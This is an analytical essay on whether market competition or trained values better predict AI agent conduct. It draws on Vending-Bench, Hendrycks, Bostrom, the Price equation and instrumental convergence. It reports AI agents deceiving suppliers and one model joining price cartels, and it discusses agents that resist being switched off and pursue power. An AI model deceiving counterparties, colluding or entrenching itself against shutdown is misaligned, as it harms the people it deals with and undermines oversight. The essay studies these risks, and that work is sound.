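# Competition and trained values as predictors of AI agent behavior

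## What it means for competition to predict behavior

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals. When several agents compete for the same money, customers, energy or computing power, two kinds of facts could explain what they do. The first kind concerns the competition: what is scarce, who the rivals are, and what happens to the loser. The second concerns training, which leaves some AI models more inclined than others to tell the truth or keep a bargain. Researchers disagree about how much training still matters once competition becomes intense, and about whether a population of competing agents can keep values that put them at a disadvantage.

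Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, tests how well AI models run a simulated business. An agent starts with a vending machine and $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In a variant, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and collaborate, but each gets its own score.

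Suppose two observers must forecast, before the year begins, which agents will lie to a supplier and which will fix prices with a rival. The first knows the rules and payoffs but not which models are playing. This observer can work out what an agent would earn by lying or by joining a cartel, but has to make the same forecast for every agent. The second knows how each developer trained its model but nothing about the game. This observer can perhaps guess which agent is the most honest, but not how strong the incentive to lie or fix prices will be.

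Results from September 2026 would have partly supported each observer. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers but none joined a price cartel, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Vending-Bench is simulated, but in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. One of these businesses, a shop for same-day funeral programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

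### Trained values and prompted goals

The agents in these tests are language models combined with software that gives them a memory, tools and a way to act, such as an email account. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further to favor some kinds of answer over others. An agent's trained values are the stable preferences and rules of conduct that training gives the model. A model that refuses to invent a rival's quote across many different jobs has a trained value in this sense, whether or not it is conscious or has feelings.

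A prompted goal, by contrast, is an instruction that someone writes into the agent's input for a particular job. In its test, Andon Labs prompted the agent to maximize profits and warned that it would be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. Prompts can also include rules of conduct. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines companies that add "don't break the law" to an agent's goal, and less responsible ones that write "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. If two copies of one model behave differently under those two prompts, their trained values cannot explain the difference.

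The vending test is useful because every model gets the same prompt, tools and location, so differences in conduct have to come mostly from the models. But those differences may not come from the models' values. An agent may stay out of a cartel because it objects to price-fixing, or because the idea never came up in its planning. A forecaster who assumes the first explanation when the second is true will be badly wrong about the next, more capable version.

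Zhang and colleagues sort the influences on an agent's behavior into intrinsic attributes, environmental constraints and behavioral feedback. Trained values are intrinsic attributes. Competition works through the other two, since a market limits what an agent can do and each sale or loss changes what it does next. In their view, the model enables behavior but does not determine it. This framework is reasonable, but it leaves open how much each influence contributes when they favor opposite behaviors.

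### What makes competition strong

Competition for a resource is strong when the resource is scarce, when rivals want the same units of it, and when an agent's survival or growth depends on how much it gets. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), declines to define competition but suggests that it should involve agents on both sides (two rocks colliding don't compete, even if the bigger one survives), that the outcome should not be mere luck, and that something should search over strategies, whether by deliberate planning or by natural variation followed by selection. He is most interested in cases where winning one round gives the winner more power and influence in the next.

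The extreme case is what economists call Malthusian competition, in which a population grows until its resources barely support it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), cites plankton and bacteria as populations that already live this way. Such a population has almost no slack, meaning spare resources that let an agent survive while acting on a value that puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

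Vending-Bench 2 is far from that extreme. The daily fee comes to $730 over a year, so an agent that sold nothing would use up its $500 after 250 days, and its run would end once it had missed the fee for more than ten days in a row. But the tenth-best model on Andon Labs' leaderboard finished the year with more than $7,300 on average. An agent like that could pass up many profitable lies and stay in business. When it lies anyway, the instruction to maximize its balance is a more likely cause than any threat to its survival, so its conduct is weak evidence of how it would behave under real scarcity.

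### A two-by-two example

In a hypothetical example, Model A deals honestly 90% of the time when resources are plentiful, and Model B does so 70% of the time. Scarcity might then affect them in either of two ways.

| Invented example | Model A: honest deals | Model B: honest deals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Scarcity, if behavior converges | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
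| Scarcity, if the gap widens | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

Convergence means that the differences between agents' behavior shrink as competition gets stronger. Suppose two models show a behavior 90% and 70% of the time when resources are plentiful, but 20% and 19% of the time when they are scarce. Under scarcity, a forecaster who knows only the environment can predict 19.5% for both models and be off by half a point. A forecaster who knows only how the models behaved in plenty would predict 90% and 70%, and be off by 70 and 51 points. Competition is a much better predictor here, and knowing which model is which adds almost nothing.

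If the honesty rates under scarcity are instead 60% for Model A and 10% for Model B, competition has again made both models less honest. The best single forecast for the two is now 35%, which misses each by 25 points, whereas in plenty it was 80% and missed each by only 10. Knowing only the environment therefore predicts each model's behavior less accurately under scarcity than in plenty. Knowing only the training produces even larger errors, of 30 and 60 points, but it does identify the more honest model. A forecaster needs to know both the environment and the training, and also how they interact, because competition reduces Model B's honesty much more than Model A's.

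Average honesty falls from 80% to 19.5% in one version and to 35% in the other. An experimenter who reported only these averages could easily conclude that competition had overridden training in both versions, when it did so in only one. Agents can all shift in the same direction without converging, so an experiment needs at least two models and at least two levels of competition to tell the difference. Many experiments vary only one of these.

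The choice of measure also matters. Suppose extreme scarcity reduced honest dealing to 4% for Model A and 1% for Model B. The gap would be just 3 percentage points, which looks like convergence, but Model A would still deal honestly four times as often as Model B. Whether that difference is worth knowing depends on what the forecast is for.

### Three routes from competition to conduct

The example doesn't explain why honesty fell. Competition can change what agents do because they respond to it, because it selects some agents over others, or because they are retrained, and a table of percentages would look much the same in each case.

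Response means that an agent changes its behavior to suit its incentives while its values stay the same. For example, an agent that haggles gently when it has cash and harshly when it is nearly broke may have the same preferences in both situations.

Under selection, agents with some traits gain share and others lose it, so the population changes even if no agent does. Suppose five copies of Model A and five of Model B run machines under scarcity and are honest at the invented rates of 60% and 10%. Average honesty is 35%. If three of the Model A agents go bankrupt and the owners replace them with Model B, the average drops to 20%, though neither model has changed. If customers had rewarded honesty, Model A could have replaced Model B instead and raised the average. The competitive cost of a value, written *s*, is the share of growth per round that an agent gives up by holding it. If an agent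 would have grown to 100 copies without the value and grows to 95 with it, *s* is 0.05.

Selection can happen without any company going bankrupt. Hendrycks expects corporations with less capable AI designs to copy more capable ones, which would spread the winning design. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a similar point about human groups in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Once one group gains an advantage, he said, the others must either adopt its ways or lose their resources to it. With AI agents, a company could adopt a rival's ways by keeping its own model and letting it bargain harder, which relies on response, or by replacing its model with the rival's, which is part of selection.

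In retraining, a developer trains the next version of the agent on the behavior that won. For example, the developer might train it on the most profitable vending runs. If those runs contain invented quotes, the next version may learn to invent quotes, and may keep doing so even when it doesn't need to. It may also learn something narrower, such as a tactic for one kind of supplier.

Only selection and retraining change which values exist. One way to tell the routes apart is to make resources plentiful again. If the agents had merely responded, Model A would return to 90% and Model B to 70%. After the bankruptcies above, each surviving agent would also return to its old rate, but the average would recover only to 74%, not 80%, because eight of the ten agents would now be copies of Model B. A retrained model might not recover at all. An experiment that stops while resources are still scarce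 can't distinguish these cases, so it provides little evidence about whether any value has been lost.

### Value erosion

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argues that competition could cause "value erosion" in the long run. Developers in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety, because safety comes at the expense of performance. Dafoe extends this to any human value that trades off against competitive performance, since intense competition gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice that value. Dafoe suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, the process could spread countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values.

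Dafoe's account covers both the choices people make under pressure and changes in which kinds of agent exist. Applied to AI agents, value erosion refers more narrowly to the loss of values from a population of agents because holding them is a competitive disadvantage. It has occurred if honest models have disappeared from a market because they kept losing, but not if an honest agent tells one lie to avoid bankruptcy. The definition also requires a tradeoff between the value and competitive success. If honesty brings in more business than it loses, competition will spread it.

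A common objection is that centuries of military and economic competition came with long-term gains in human welfare, so competition does not seem to erode values. Dafoe (2022), in a handbook chapter on AI governance, replies that life did not obviously improve after earlier technological revolutions such as the adoption of farming. The gains that followed the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labor more productive, so that national power increasingly depended on an educated and free population. AI could reverse that if it replaces more labor than it assists and leaves governments less in need of their citizens' support. This reply is speculative about AI, but it greatly weakens the objection. If liberty spread because it gave countries a competitive advantage, its history is very little evidence about what happens to values that give no such advantage.

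### Why ecology is a test

Biologists have long been in the position of the rules-only observer. They cannot ask a bird what it values, but they can measure the food, distances and dangers around it. They use these measurements to build optimality models, which assume that an animal maximizes a stated quantity, called the currency, such as energy gained per second. The models predict that the animal will choose the option that maximizes the currency under stated constraints, which are limits on what it can do, sense or know, such as how fast it can fly.

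Ecologists have made forecasts like this for decades, using the environment and without access to the animal's mind, and have checked them against what animals did. There is no similarly long record for AI agents. The comparison is also imperfect because natural selection had many generations to fit the bird to its food supply, whereas a language model gets its habits from human text and its developer's choices, and may be new to the market in which it competes. When an optimality model predicts animal behavior correctly, that long fitting may explain the success as much as current incentives do.

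There are three views on what to expect from AI agents under competition. Hendrycks holds that competition overrides trained values, because natural selection will favor selfish agents with weak moral constraints and the designers' intentions will soon stop mattering. A second view is that agents will act alike but keep their own goals. This follows from the assumption in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) that agents with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy and differ only in how they use what they win. Beren Millidge argues that values can survive competition or even arise from it, because cooperation is a strong competitive strategy and many human values began as ways of keeping cooperation going.

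## The view that competition overrides trained values

The argument that competition will override whatever values its participants start with is older than language models. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Bostrom argued that past progress may have been luck, and that the traits people care about could stop being useful. He was responding to the optimistic belief that evolution will probably keep producing things worth having because it has already produced minds, science and two centuries of rising incomes.

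Most of the competitors in his paper are uploads, software copies of human minds made by scanning brains. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, so a population of uploads could double within days. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their abilities to specialist modules, including arithmetic, language and eventually the management of their own lives, because buying these services is cheaper than doing the work themselves. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves fall behind, and the economy may end up with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work, since humor, friendship and sport no longer help anyone compete.

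Competition can override trained values even if nobody wants it to and only a few agents start the process. Suppose 99% of agents spend some of their resources on things they enjoy, and 1% put everything into growth. The 1% grows faster, so its share keeps rising until it makes up nearly the whole population. Persuading almost everyone to keep good values therefore doesn't help much. Bostrom adds that countries or companies that expect to lose this contest may give up the activities they value before any rival displaces them. They would be responding to incentives, which could change their behavior long before selection does.

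The blogger Scott Alexander generalized the argument in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, rats land on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. Once the island is full, a sect of rats that gives up art for foraging loses slightly fewer members each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. Alexander expects the same of companies and countries whenever they can trade some other value for a competitive advantage. For now, he thinks, spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through institutions such as law hold the process back. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* calls this too pessimistic and suggests that making the agents 95% selfish instead of 100% would change the outcome. That reply is reasonable when a fixed set of agents is choosing how to behave, but it is weaker against selection,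 which would remove the remaining 5% of unselfishness if it put agents at a competitive disadvantage.

Hendrycks applies the argument to AI agents, explaining that an agent with weak constraints has an advantage because it has more options. It may behave just like a law-abiding agent on most days, but it does better on the few occasions when breaking the law is profitable and nobody will notice. Suppose that on one deal in twenty, an agent could raise its profit by 20% with a lie that nobody would detect. An agent that tells those lies earns about 1% more overall than an honest one. If growth depends entirely on profit, the honest agent's competitive cost *s* is about 0.01.

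This reasoning assumes that the extra options don't change how others treat the agent. Customers may pay more to deal with agents they can tell never lie, as those who think competition produces cooperation expect. Hendrycks accepts that AIs may come to cooperate with each other, but doubts that this would protect people, who would have little to offer agents far more capable than themselves.

### When natural selection applies

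Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, by which he means that their behavior spreads their own design at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it to. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs has more offspring as a result, even if that isn't its aim.

Hendrycks argues that selection could work on software, using conditions stated by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. A population evolves by natural selection if it has variation, inheritance and differential success. AI agents would vary because companies customize them for different jobs and give them different goals and limits.

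Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention, means that later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones. This doesn't require reproduction. A developer who copies a model, modifies it, trains a new one on its output or reuses its training data will carry some of its traits forward. Even a model trained from scratch will resemble its predecessors if the developer keeps the methods that worked.

Differential success means that some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks points out that users will adopt agents that only seem useful as well as agents that are. He also compares an agent that is easy to switch off with one so integrated into a company's operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to still be running in a few years, even if nobody designed it to resist being switched off.

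A formula known as the Price equation expresses these conditions mathematically. Let *z* be an agent's trait, such as the percentage of its deals that are honest, and let *w* be the number of successors it leaves in the next round. Capital letters stand for population averages:

*W* × Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

The left side is the change in the average trait, Δ*Z*, multiplied by the average number of successors. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures whether agents with more of the trait leave more or fewer successors. It is negative if honest agents tend to leave fewer. The last term covers changes in transmission. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an agent and its own successors, and E averages that difference, giving more weight to agents with more successors.

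In the earlier bankruptcy example, Model A (60% honest) went from five copies to two, so *w* is 0.4 for each of its agents. Model B (10% honest) went from five copies to eight, so *w* is 1.6 for each of its agents. The average *W* is 1. The covariance is −15 percentage points, and the transmission term is zero because neither model changed. Average honesty therefore falls from 35% to 20%, as before. If retraining had also made every successor 5 points less honest, the transmission term would have been −5 points and average honesty would have fallen to 15%.

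The equation is true of any population, so it cannot show that honest agents will lose. That depends on the sign of the covariance, which Hendrycks has to argue for separately. The equation does show that a positive transmission term could offset the decline in honesty. A term of 15 points, perhaps from developers repairing each new version, would have kept average honesty at 35% despite the bankruptcies.

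### How quickly a costly value disappears

If the competitive cost *s* stays constant, the rate of loss is easy to work out. In each round, agents that hold the value grow by a factor of 1 − *s* relative to their rivals. The odds of holding the value, meaning the number of holders divided by the number of rivals, shrink by that same factor:

odds after *n* rounds = starting odds × (1 − *s*)ⁿ

When the share of a population that holds the value falls from 99% to 1%, the odds of holding it fall from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. This takes ln(9,801) ÷ −ln(1 − *s*) rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm.

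| Competitive cost *s* | Rounds from 99% to 50% | Rounds from 99% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.001 | 4,593 | 9,186 |
| 0 | never | never |

Even a small competitive disadvantage is therefore enough, provided there are many rounds. The time this takes depends on what counts as a round. With *s* at 0.05, 180 rounds would take 180 years if companies replaced their agents annually, but about three and a half years if they did so weekly. Hendrycks therefore stresses the number of generations and suggests that AIs could eventually pass through many of them in minutes. That is speculative, and copying an agent many times in a minute doesn't produce a round of selection unless some copies have time to do better than others. A minute is too short, for example, for a vending business run by an agent to fail.

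The loss is also uneven over time. With *s* at 0.05, about 91% of agents would still hold the value after 45 rounds, but only half would after 90 and about 9% after 135. The share falls slowly when nearly all agents hold the value or nearly all lack it, and fastest when the population is evenly split. An observer who checked a market during the first 45 rounds could easily conclude that the value was safe.

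A value's share can fall even while the number of agents holding it grows. Suppose rivals double every round while agents with the value multiply by 1.9, which again makes *s* 0.05. Both groups grow, but the value's share drops to 1% in 180 rounds. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of loss from extinction but still counts it as a disaster, because the faster-growing agents would use up resources that could have gone to something better. For a forecaster, the falling share means almost all the behavior in the market would come from agents without the value, even if the remaining holders never changed and were doing well.

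### The economists' version

Economists have their own argument for ignoring what competitors think or want, and it doesn't require anyone's values to change. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that firms often can't know which choice will maximize profit, but competition keeps those that make a profit, whatever their reasons. He imagined travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had filling stations. An economist who knew where the fuel was could predict which road would still have traffic without knowing the drivers' plans.

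Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) went further, with an argument that doesn't require anyone to fail. It showed that people who choose at random will still, on average, buy less of something when its price goes up. For example, suppose each of many households has $100 and divides it at random between two goods that cost $1 each. On average, they buy 50 units of each. If the price of one doubles, they still spend an average of $50 on it but get only 25 units. Their limited budgets produce this result even though their preferences play no part. Ladley says the market creates "system-level rationality" in this way, and notes that the approach made little further progress until researchers could simulate individual traders on computers.

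The best-known simulation comes from Gode and Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They compared markets of 12 business students with markets in which simple programs replaced the students. Both used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an ask. The programs, called zero-intelligence traders, picked their bids and asks at random, with no strategy, memory or learning.

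In one version of the simulation, a budget constraint kept buyers from bidding more than the item was worth to them and sellers from asking less than it cost them. The other version had no such limit. The measure was allocative efficiency, the percentage of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. With the constraint, random traders brought efficiency "close to 100 percent". Without it, the simulations did not reach efficient outcomes, according to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*.

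A small hypothetical market shows why the constraint matters. One buyer values an item at $100 and another at $60, while one seller's cost is $40 and another's is $80. The best outcome is a single trade between the $100 buyer and the $40 seller, for a gain of $60. Traders without the constraint will eventually make two trades, and the total gain is then $40, or 67% of the maximum, regardless of who trades with whom. Under the constraint, the $60 buyer can't buy from the $80 seller, so the market can reach the full $60, though it may not.

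Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motivation or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat object that the constraint keeping buyers from bidding more than an item is worth to them isn't part of the auction. If a buyer values an item at $100 but has $200 in cash, the people running the market have no reason to stop a bid of $150, and they don't know what the item is worth to the buyer. The bid stays under $100 because the buyer is unwilling to take a loss. On this account, Gode and Sunder built rational behavior into the programs and then attributed its effect to the market. This objection seems right, and it makes the result much less surprising.

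The constraint also limits what the experiment can show about values. An agent that knowingly sold at a loss to help a customer would violate it, so the programming kept such agents out of the efficient markets. The simulations therefore can't show that competition would override that kind of generosity.

The evidence on prices is also weak. Gode and Sunder reported that prices converged toward the theoretical equilibrium, but Gjerstad and Shachat found that they kept swinging widely. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 in the simulations and 1.70 with people. Adding a simple learning rule to the programs reduced the simulated figure to 1.74. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the efficiency result but finds that it depends on a subtle assumption about the market's procedures. Sunder's *The importance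 of structural rationality* (2023) describes some market outcomes as robust to trader intelligence and others as sensitive to it.

The economists' version survives these criticisms as a claim about totals. Someone who knew the rules and the costs could forecast the total gains from trade quite accurately, but not any single bid, because the bids were random. The total also does not reflect some of the conduct that matters most with AI agents. If an agent lies to a supplier and gets $10 off a deal that would have gone ahead anyway, the supplier loses $10, the agent gains $10 and allocative efficiency stays the same. A market could therefore be 99% efficient whether or not its traders were honest. This gives a forecaster good reason to ignore values when predicting how much a market produces, but very little when predicting who deceives whom.

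### Does competition make people behave worse?

Experiments on people test individual conduct more directly. In an influential study, more participants were willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Follow-up studies with other designs gave conflicting results. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by having many research teams test the same question at once.

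The researchers invited teams to design an online experiment with a competitive condition and a control condition. They received 95 designs and picked 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments, about 400 to each. The teams decided what would count as competition and as moral behavior. In one design, participants solved number puzzles and reported their own scores for £0.10 per correct answer, and the competitive condition added a £0.70 bonus for reporting more than a random opponent. That team used overreporting as its measure of immoral behavior. In another design, participants competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity.

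Huber and colleagues pooled all 45 designs and found that competition made behavior slightly worse (Cohen's *d* = −0.086, 95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If behavior is normally distributed, an effect of −0.086 means that a random person from the competitive condition would behave worse than a random person from the control condition about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

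Results varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Four designs showed a statistically significant negative effect by the researchers' strict threshold, and one showed a significant positive effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a normal distribution, competition would improve moral behavior in roughly 30% of designs. Someone who ran one randomly chosen design should expect a result anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308, so that result would be nearly useless for deciding whether competition does harm. Ratings of the designs' quality explained almost none of the variation between designs.

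Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect depended on whether immoral behavior helped people win, as it did in 26 of the 45 designs, or on whether there was a cash incentive for winning. But they had limited statistical power to compare groups of designs, and the experiments differed in many ways at once.

These results are evidence against a strong version of the view, in which a competitive situation is enough to override people's moral habits. They provide little evidence about the argument from selection, because participants had plenty of slack: the experiments were short, the stakes were small, and nobody who behaved well was excluded from the next round. The experiments also compared only average behavior, so they can't show whether behavior converged. Different designs produced conflicting results, which is a reason for caution in research on AI agents too, where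 general conclusions often rest on a single simulated market.

### What the argument needs

Selection can remove a value only if holding it is a competitive disadvantage. Hendrycks uses the history of AI as evidence that safety has been one. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, used explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems based on deep learning were more versatile and performed better, and developers chose them even though nobody could read their reasoning in the same way. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that honesty or respect for the law also makes a model less competitive, since a model can be both more capable and more honest than the one it replaces.

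The growth disadvantage *s* also depends on laws and institutions. If an agent gains 1% in growth by lying, a penalty that lowers its growth by 1% on average reduces *s* to zero. Bostrom similarly proposes taxing the kinds of uploads that threaten to crowd out the good ones and subsidizing those worth keeping. He thinks only a singleton could keep this up, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a world government or a stable alliance. A single country that taxed its most competitive agents would lose ground to countries that didn't, so the same selection would start again between countries. This is a serious problem for any local rule that makes an economy less productive, but much less of one for a rule against fraud, which may well make the economy more productive.

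The argument also requires an absence of slack. The arithmetic above assumes that any advantage turns into faster growth, so a value loses share even when all the agents are thriving. Slack can keep an advantage from affecting growth. If one vending agent finishes the year with $7,300 and another with $8,000, both stay in business, and no selection takes place unless the owner of the first switches models. Bostrom thinks people have this kind of slack today because human reproduction is slow and most people don't try to have as many children as possible. Software can be copied quickly and cheaply, so he expects unrestricted copying to push average income down toward subsistence. How much slack AI agents have depends on whether their owners reinvest every gain in more copies or keep an agent that works well enough.

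Bostrom wants to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, but he doesn't claim that any of this will definitely happen. He also sees a way for good values to survive even a general war over resources. Advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance. Some agents with good values could then end up on the winning side, and their allies would be unable to abandon them afterwards. Plants and animals can't make such deals, so a rule that holds for species competing over one food supply may not hold for agents that can negotiate.

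Finally, selection requires traits to be inherited. Copies of a model inherit its values almost perfectly, which helps selection, but variation may be scarcer than Hendrycks expects. If every company in a market runs the same model, bankruptcies can select among prompts but not among trained values. A new version of a model also may not keep the old one's values. In an evenly split population with *s* at 0.05, competition lowers the share of agents with the value by about 1.3 percentage points per round. Developers who restored the value each round in 2.5% of the agents that lacked it would keep the population evenly split indefinitely.

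## The view that agents act alike but keep their own ends

Selection acts on conduct, so it cannot remove a value that makes no difference to how an agent competes. An agent might want to help the poor but spend nothing on them until it has beaten its rivals. Until then, it would grow as fast as an agent that cares about nobody, so the competitive disadvantage *s* of its value would be zero. Competing agents that behave alike may therefore have found the same way to win while still wanting to do different things once they have won.

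### Why different goals can produce the same conduct

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and computing power, and an agent that no longer runs can't reach its goals. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can therefore still guess some of what it will try to get. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates. The usual example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a capable agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

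Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applies the same idea to whole strategies. Whatever an AI with bad values could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money, so that its owners can decide later how to use it. Christiano proposed this as a working assumption for other arguments, not as an established fact.

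Suppose an altruist and a paperclip maximizer each start with 100 units of resources and can grow by 10% per round. If both reinvest everything for 20 rounds, each ends up with about 673 units, which the altruist then uses to build hospitals and the maximizer uses to make paperclips. If the altruist instead gave away 1% of its resources every round, it would finish with about 550 units and would have given away about 56. Waiting keeps the altruist level with the maximizer, and it also does more for the altruist's cause unless help is worth much more now than later.

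An impatient altruist that spends 30 units at the start and reinvests the rest still holds 41% of the combined resources from then on, because both sides grow at the same rate. Christiano argues that caring less about the long term gives rivals a one-time advantage like this without changing how the competition works afterwards. Wei Dai objected in a comment on the post that a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of the future's value. Both points seem right, but a single loss is much less dangerous to a value than a small loss in every round, which would eventually shrink the altruist's share to almost nothing.

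On this view, agents' behavior should converge while competition is strong and diverge again once it eases. A forecaster who knew only the environment would predict behavior well during the contest but poorly after it. This can be tested as described earlier, by making resources plentiful again and seeing whether the differences between the models return. If the view is right, nobody can identify the altruist by watching the contest, so an owner would learn which agent to trust with the winnings only after one of them had won.

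The contest also has to ease at some point, because an altruist that must reinvest everything forever never builds a hospital, and its values make no difference to the world. Even then, an agent can postpone only some values. It can put off building hospitals, but it can't put off honesty, because lying to its suppliers for 20 rounds already violates that value. Strategy-stealing therefore protects values about using resources much better than it protects rules about getting them. In a market like Vending-Bench Arena, most of the trained values that people worry about are rules about getting resources.

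### Doubts about instrumental convergence

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that people often treat as one: that power would help most agents reach their goals, and that most agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI agent with several values could turn down a profitable strategy for the same reason, and so act differently from its rivals.

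Thorstad offers an exchange with GPT-4o as evidence that AI models can weigh goals in this way. He asked the model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence of how models behave under competition, since the model had no rival and nothing to gain from a different answer.

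Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence and finds some truth in it. He models a rational agent with randomly chosen preferences and defines power, roughly, as having a wider range of results to choose from. Under several versions of that definition, this agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But he proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options, because agents with different preferences want different kinds of power.

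His proof can be illustrated with four possible outcomes and two options. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers A, which rules that outcome out, whereas B leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. In a market, the first agent might buy insurance while the second borrows to expand, although both are rational and face the same choices.

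Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which nearly every agent would want. It may predict little in a world with many powerful parties, where no agent can get close to such power and trying is risky. A lack of slack is therefore a better reason to expect competing agents to act alike than the usefulness of power. If every agent that fails to match the best strategy goes bankrupt, agents that would have preferred different kinds of power must all follow that strategy to survive.

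The view also assumes that agents keep their ends while they compete. The usual argument is that a paperclip maximizer that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reply that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take a means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that rational agents with randomly selected desires would still have a bias toward preserving those desires. The two results are compatible, since a bias toward keeping a desire is weaker than a rational requirement to keep it. Neither result settles much about whether today's AI agents will keep their ends, because developers decide what to train into the next version, whatever the current one would prefer.

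### Labor, values and the things people value

In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith accepts that human workers will eventually lose to AI at almost every job. He doesn't think human values must lose too, because he distinguishes labor from the values that direct it and from the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labor, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. The children don't have to be good at fighting. Similarly, AI assistants might earn money and win conflicts for people, then give them the resources to spend as they like.

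Carlsmith finds this picture strange and suspects that values and the ability to pursue them can't be separated so cleanly. He adopts it anyway to isolate the hardest version of the problem, which is whether good values would still be at a disadvantage because of their content, even if developers could make an AI pursue any values they chose at no extra expense.

His answer depends on distinguishing negative-sum races from failures of strategy-stealing. In a negative-sum race, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. For example, an altruist and a rival with 100 units each might both spend 40 on weapons without either gaining an advantage. The altruist still has half of what remains, so strategy-stealing has worked, but the total has fallen from 200 to 120. Both agents would prefer to spend 5 each, so they have a reason to make a treaty. Carlsmith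 is fairly hopeful about such races because better technology may make commitments more credible.

When strategy-stealing fails, the altruist's share shrinks, and the winner has no reason to agree to limit competition. Carlsmith thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate this problem well enough from competition that leaves everyone worse off. In Alexander's story of the island rats, a pact to keep making art would appeal to every rat if they all missed the art, but not to a sect that preferred foraging.

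### Where copying the winner fails

His main example of such a sect is a population of "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer that reaches a new galaxy wants to save it for paperclips, whereas locusts might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An altruist that copied this strategy would destroy the resources it came for. It also can't negotiate a slower pace, because locusts want to burn the resources for its own sake.

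Carlsmith admits that this example is slightly unfair. He picked the one value system that a treaty can't reach, and the process that creates real competitors may never produce it. Good values would probably be at a disadvantage against some possible rival, so finding one proves little. But the problem can arise even if agents aren't complete locusts. If wanting growth for its own sake gives even a small advantage, competition favors agents that want it slightly more than their rivals do.

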